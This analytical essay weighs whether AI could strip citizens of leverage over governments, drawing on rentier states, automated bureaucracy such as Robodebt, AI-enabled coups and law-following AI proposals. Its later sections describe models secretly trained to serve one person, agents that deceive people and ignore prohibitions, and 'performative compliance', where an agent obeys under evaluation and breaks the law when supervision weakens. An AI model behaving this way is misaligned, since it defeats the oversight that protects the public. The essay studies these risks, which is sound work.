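According to the Congressional Budget Office, individual income and payroll taxes supplied more than four-fifths of U.S. federal revenue in fiscal 2024. Most of that money came from people's work, and some came from their investments. A government funded this way gains when its citizens are healthy and skilled, whether or not its officials care about them.

Suppose a ruler cares only about revenue. Spending 10 on schools raises wages by 30 over the following years, and a 40 per cent tax on the increase brings him 12, so he builds the schools. Machines then take over much of the work, and the same schools raise wages by only 15. He would get back only 6 of the 10 he spent, so he stops building, although the schools would still raise wages by more than they cost.

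An elected government might keep the schools open because parents vote. The loss of the tax incentive therefore does the most damage where voters already have little power, and it adds less danger in a healthy democracy than the argument from taxes alone implies.

### What oil states show

The nearest existing example is a *rentier state*, which lives on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxing its people's work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses this comparison to argue that governments will lose their incentive to look after citizens if they come to live on taxes from AI. It recommends that legislatures pass a tax on AI use while they still have that incentive. As evidence, it claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty".

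That describes Venezuela in recent years fairly well, but it fits the other two poorly, because their governments have spent oil money on free health care and public jobs for citizens. Their citizens' lack of say in government is a separate problem. Oil income may leave people comfortable but powerless, so a study of incomes alone would miss what worries Kulveit and colleagues.

Political scientists also disagree about whether oil causes the powerlessness. In 2001 Michael Ross examined 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that oil money lets rulers tax their people very little, which reduces demands for a say in government, and that it also helps them pay for more soldiers and police.

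Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. They followed countries over time, some from the nineteenth century, and found no sign that growing dependence on resources made them more authoritarian. They suggested that badly governed countries may depend on oil because few other industries develop there. In 2014 Ross and Jørgen Andersen reanalysed the same data and found that oil had hindered democracy, but only since about 1980. Before the 1970s foreign companies kept most of the profits, but governments then nationalized the industry.

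If Ross and Andersen are right, it matters who receives the income from AI. A state that collected most of it might behave like an oil state. If a few companies kept it instead, the state would depend on them, and ordinary citizens would be no better off. Norway, however, was a democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one. Its example supports the advice to settle the tax early, and is evidence against the idea that unearned revenue always corrupts a government.

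Qatar suggests that being needed is not enough to protect people. Nearly nine in ten of its residents are foreigners, and its economy depends far more on their work than on that of its citizens. The citizens receive most of the benefits, while the migrant workers have few rights and no vote. The state needs migrant labour, but it can easily replace any particular migrant.

### Soldiers, police and officials

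A ruler who has oil revenue and doesn't need his citizens' taxes still needs people to guard him, and may need some citizens to police the rest. Those people can resist. South Korea's soldiers showed in 2024 that even obeying slowly can defeat an unlawful order. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a government with automated surveillance and security forces would no longer depend on such people's cooperation, and so would lose another reason for restraint.

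The argument is a forecast when applied to the use of force, because no government has yet replaced its army or police with machines. Armed drones have spread quickly, but people still build, launch and repair them, and decide where to send them.

Machines had taken over some office decisions years before ChatGPT. In 2002 the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how computers had changed the agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. Officials had once judged each case. Later they filled in forms on a screen that guided their decisions, and eventually software decided routine cases by itself. The power to interpret the rules had passed to the people who designed the system. Australia's Robodebt scheme repeated the process with much worse results, and its case officers' doubts stopped mattering.

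An institution can keep its staff but stop using their judgment. Australia's aged-care assessors kept their jobs when the government removed their power to override an algorithm. A count of jobs lost to AI wouldn't show this change. A better measure would be how many decisions staff can still stop or change, and how often they do.

The next stage may look like ordinary office work with an AI assistant. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, argues that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. A team whose human member defers to the software could win because it is cheaper or faster, even if its work reflects that person's values less well than she would like. The study found severe signs of such deference in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But these were private users seeking help, and nobody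 seems to have similarly counted how often officials defer to AI when deciding other people's cases.

### Coups that need fewer people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a faster danger, in which someone deliberately seizes power. Doing so today takes many helpers, including soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom can refuse, stall or warn the press. The paper suggests that advanced AI could reduce the need for these helpers in three ways.

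- A head of state or company could replace staff with AI systems loyal to that leader alone.
- A developer could secretly train systems to serve one person, and governments might then install them in the army without knowing it.
- A small group could have sole use of the best systems for planning, hacking and designing weapons, and so outmatch everyone else.

Suppose a plot needs ten commanders to obey, and each has a 90 per cent chance of doing so. If they decide separately, the chance that all ten obey is only 35 per cent (0.9 to the power of ten). If machines that always obey replace five of them, the chance rises to 59 per cent. If machines replace all ten, it rises to 100 per cent, because nobody is left who could refuse. Real officers watch one another, as those in Seoul did, so the true figures would differ, but the chance would still rise with each replacement.

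Using one model in many posts can also benefit the public. If ten commanding posts ran on a single model trained to refuse unlawful orders, all ten would refuse them. Automation thus replaces many separate human decisions with a few choices by whoever trains the model, so the outcome depends much more on those choices.

The need for human helpers has never been a very strong defence against coups. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2010, of which 227, about half, succeeded. These figures leave out plots that never began because the plotters could not find enough support, so they understate how much the need for helpers deters coups. But plotters who do attempt a coup often find all the helpers they need.

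The two arguments also differ about who loses. In gradual disempowerment, even presidents and chief executives could eventually lose control, whereas a coup leaves somebody in charge. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes that its author calls "very rough", argues that the first outcome is hard to believe if AI systems do what their users want. Only a few dozen people would lead the main governments and AI companies, truthful AI advisers would warn them of what was coming, and they could agree to prevent it. The notes estimate that everybody losing control this way is about a tenth as likely as a few people ending up with extreme power.

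That ratio is only a guess, but the reasoning behind it is sound for the people at the top. But most citizens could lose the protection of being needed while their leaders stayed secure, and for those citizens the outcome would be much like that of a coup.

### When being needed protects people

Being needed for their work helps people only if they can refuse to do it. The cotton economy of the American South depended on enslaved workers, but this gave them almost no protection, because their owners could use violence to keep them working. Free workers with scarce skills can do much better. In 2023, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit after the board fired Sam Altman, and he was reinstated within days.

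The staff's power to withhold work protects the people affected by an institution less reliably than it protects the staff. The hundreds of thousands of Australians who received Robodebt letters had nothing the department needed, so their protection depended on whether officials minded what was happening and whether those who minded had any power. A strike at the department might have raised the officers' pay without cancelling the debts.

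Human staff have also carried out the worst crimes of the last century. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning reconstructed how a German police battalion of about 500 men, many of them middle-aged and from Hamburg, murdered Jews in occupied Poland. Before its first massacre, at the village of Józefów in July 1942, the commander offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to the task. About a dozen stepped forward. Others dropped out during the day, and the rest shot some 1,500 people. Browning estimates that 10 to 20 per cent of the men assigned to the shooting avoided it, and found that they suffered no serious punishment.

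This case gives reason to doubt that human conscience will restrain a state. The men could see what they were doing and would have faced only minor consequences for refusing. Most went along anyway, out of conformity, ambition, hatred or a wish not to leave the work to their comrades.

Kulveit and colleagues can answer that they need only claim that human reluctance is worth having even if it often fails. A battalion of machines with no rule against murder would have had no dropouts. But the example weakens the case for keeping people in every post, because if four-fifths of them will follow a monstrous order, a society needs other protections whether people or machines do the work.

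### What machines might do better

People who can bend a rule out of kindness can also bend it for a bribe. Between 2010 and 2012 the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied a new way of paying wages and pensions to poor people in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, using cards that checked the recipient's fingerprints. The government introduced the cards in a random order across districts with about 19 million people. Payments became faster, officials and middlemen stole less, and most recipients preferred the new system.

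A later experiment in another state, Jharkhand, had a worse result. The government required fingerprint checks for subsidized food, but the checks alone did not reduce theft, and recipients who had not yet registered an identity number lost about a tenth of their rations. A shopkeeper who knew these families might have served them anyway, as a sympathetic clerk might have served the widow who had no bill in her own name.

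Neither system used advanced AI, and people still worked at the counter in both. Even so, the results make it hard to generalize about whether removing officials' discretion helps or harms people, because it helps people officials steal from but hurts people the rules overlook. A government can find out which group is larger only by checking, as these researchers did.

More capable machines might avoid the trade-off by judging unusual cases well. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI which shared people's values could outperform "selfish, close-minded, incompetent" humans, so refusing to hand decisions over to it could be the worse mistake. Applicants at a housing office might well prefer a patient machine that never took bribes. But a citizen who gets excellent decisions but cannot change them is in the same position as the slave with a kind master, because her welfare depends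 on the goodwill of whoever controls the machine.

### Whether votes and ownership would survive

People can influence institutions without working for them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper proposing that AI agents act through a special type of corporation, considers the objection that such corporations would gradually disempower people. It answers that people will still elect representatives and regulate AI. They could also tax the new wealth and distribute it to those who lose their jobs, or to everyone.

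Ownership could survive too. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if nobody earns wages and AI systems own nothing, all income belongs to human owners of capital. But few people own much capital. Suppose that in an economy of ten people, one owns three-quarters of the capital and the other nine share the rest equally. Machines then triple output and take over all the work.

| | Total output | The owner's income | Income of each of the other nine | Share of income going to the nine |
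|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 100 (60 wages, 40 capital) | 36 | 7.1 | 64% |
| Machines do the work, no tax | 300 (all capital) | 225 | 8.3 | 25% |
| Machines do the work, half of all income taxed and shared equally | 300 (all capital) | 127.5 | 19.2 | 57.5% |

Without a tax, the nine become slightly richer but much less important, while the tax would make them nearly three times as rich as they were. They have nine of the ten votes, so they should be able to pass it as long as the owner cannot move the machines abroad, buy the election or ignore the result.

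An election result takes effect only if somebody counts the votes, collects the taxes and removes any president who won't leave. People do those jobs now, and some of them would refuse to help a loser stay in office. If a government automated those jobs, the right to vote could remain in the law, but whether it still worked would depend on whose orders the machines followed.

People do not have much control today, so it is easy to exaggerate how much would be lost. In most democracies, a majority of citizens who wanted a particular data centre switched off tomorrow could not make it happen, because property rights and courts stand in the way, often for good reason. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a forum post by a newcomer to the field, argues that accounts of the danger assume institutions work well to begin with. Robodebt and Horizon caused harm even though many people worked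 in the institutions responsible for them.

### Resistance

People might also resist long before they lose their influence. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, they show a society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", although past technologies have provoked movements, laws and open conflict. He thinks fear of powerful AI could disrupt societies before the AI arrives, and calls such a break a *social singularity*.

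Small examples of the feedback Jedlička has in mind already exist. The Australian Senate voted to restore the aged-care override within a year of its removal, and scientists at AI companies asked for a way to slow down their own work. He is probably right that a smooth decline is one of the less likely futures.

But resistance depends on the same leverage that the argument expects to shrink. Strikes work when employers need the workers, and a protest outside a parliament is safer when soldiers are reluctant to suppress it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that people can deal with the problems as they appear, since a slow danger gives them time to learn. That would be sensible if their leverage stayed constant, but if it shrinks, a reform that is easy to win in the first year could be out of reach by the tenth.

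### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

If soldiers and officials protect the public partly by refusing illegal orders, one remedy is to build machines that refuse them too. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents should have legal duties of their own and should obey the law even when their users tell them not to. The agents would not become legal persons with rights. The proposal is aimed at "AI henchmen", the paper's term for agents that loyally break the law for whoever employs them.

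Replacing people with machines matters most in governments because they command force. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, argue that an AI agent should not receive any government power until someone has verified that it will obey the law. A human official who breaks the law risks prison, but a model can't be imprisoned, so this check has to replace much of the punishment.

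The proposal has an advantage over asking machines to do what is right, because people disagree deeply about ethics, while laws are public and courts interpret them. It would also have restricted what an agent could do in some of the cases. An agent in the place of Robodebt's designers would have had to find legal authority for averaging income, and there was none. An agent sent to stop South Korea's parliament from voting would have had to put the constitution above a presidential decree.

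A rule that machines must follow the law protects people against leaders who break it, but not against bad laws. A law-following machine would have sentenced Weldon Angelos to 55 years, just as Judge Cassell did, and might not have written to the President, as he did. A government that controls the legislature can make its worst plans legal before it carries them out.

Splitting up the work would also cause problems, as it did at South Korea's election offices and in the teams of AI agents. An agent given only one harmless step of an unlawful plan will carry out that step because it has no reason to refuse.

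### Who would decide what the law requires?

The hardest cases are those in which the law is unclear or the government says it is clear. In February 2025 President Trump ordered that his and the Attorney General's interpretations of the law be "controlling" for all executive branch employees. A law-following AI agent that applied the same instruction would obey the president whenever he said an order was legal. The same problem arises with the Pentagon's insistence on using AI for "any lawful purpose", because the Pentagon's own lawyers would normally be the first to decide what is lawful.

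Leaving the decision to AI companies would be no better. An engineer in San Francisco would then decide how far an elected government may go, and voters could not remove her. Courts have the best claim to decide, but they usually rule after the event, and in the Robodebt case the department avoided a ruling by dropping the debt.

An AI agent that decided for itself which orders to refuse would make many mistakes, even if it was very accurate. Suppose a government's AI agents receive a million orders a year, of which 100 are unlawful, and they refuse 99 per cent of the unlawful orders and one in a thousand of the lawful ones. They would make 99 correct refusals and about 1,000 mistaken ones, so more than nine in ten refusals would be wrong. Officials would soon get used to overriding the refusals.

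A more workable rule would depend on what was at stake. If an agent doubted an order that a court could later undo, such as one to hold back a payment for a week, it could carry out the order and record its doubts. If the order was irreversible, such as one to fire on a crowd, the agent could stop and refer the question to judges or legislators who did not answer to the person giving the order. An army facing an invasion could not wait for a hearing, so legislators would have to decide in advance which orders needed one.

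### Whether anyone could check

Tests of AI systems have not been encouraging, although most used models that developers have since replaced. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) gave AI agents harmless requests and measured how often they broke European Union law in carrying them out. Larger models did not reliably break the law less often. The test covered only single steps, so it could not show what an agent would do over a long task.

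Military law is harder still. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 models on 519 questions based on the U.S. military's law of war, rules of engagement and ethics regulation, and found systematic failures. A model that fails such an exam is unfit to command, but passing would show only that it knew the rules, as the men at Józefów did, and not that it would follow them.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) follows the choices a model makes over a simulated crisis. Another kind of test gives a model plainly unlawful orders, such as an order to strike a forbidden target, and counts how often it refuses. The paper looks at a series of choices because war also has grey areas. A model could refuse every such order and still drift towards illegal attacks through choices that each looked defensible.

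The models may also behave well only while somebody is testing them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) accepts that the law can place duties on entities that are not legal persons, but doubts that developers can make AI systems keep obeying it. The paper cites experiments in which AI agents deceived people and ignored prohibitions, and warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law under evaluation and breaks it when supervision weakens. It proposes tests to catch this, and monitoring after deployment.

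Monitoring would not be enough if the owner could change the machine. A government that controls a model's software can retrain every copy at once to accept orders it used to refuse. Nobody could have retrained South Korea's soldiers in the hours between the president's declaration of martial law in 2024 and parliament's vote to lift it. For similar protection, a country would need to prevent any single office from altering the models, let outside inspectors examine them for hidden loyalties, and perhaps use models from different developers in important posts.

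The law-following proposal is still at an early stage. O'Keefe and colleagues called their article "only a first step", and *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems as a "plausibly desirable" technology. The governments that most need restraining are also the customers for these machines, and they have little reason to buy ones that might refuse their orders. A legislature or court would therefore have to require law-following systems while people still hold the posts, because afterwards it might have to rely on the same machines to enforce the requirement.
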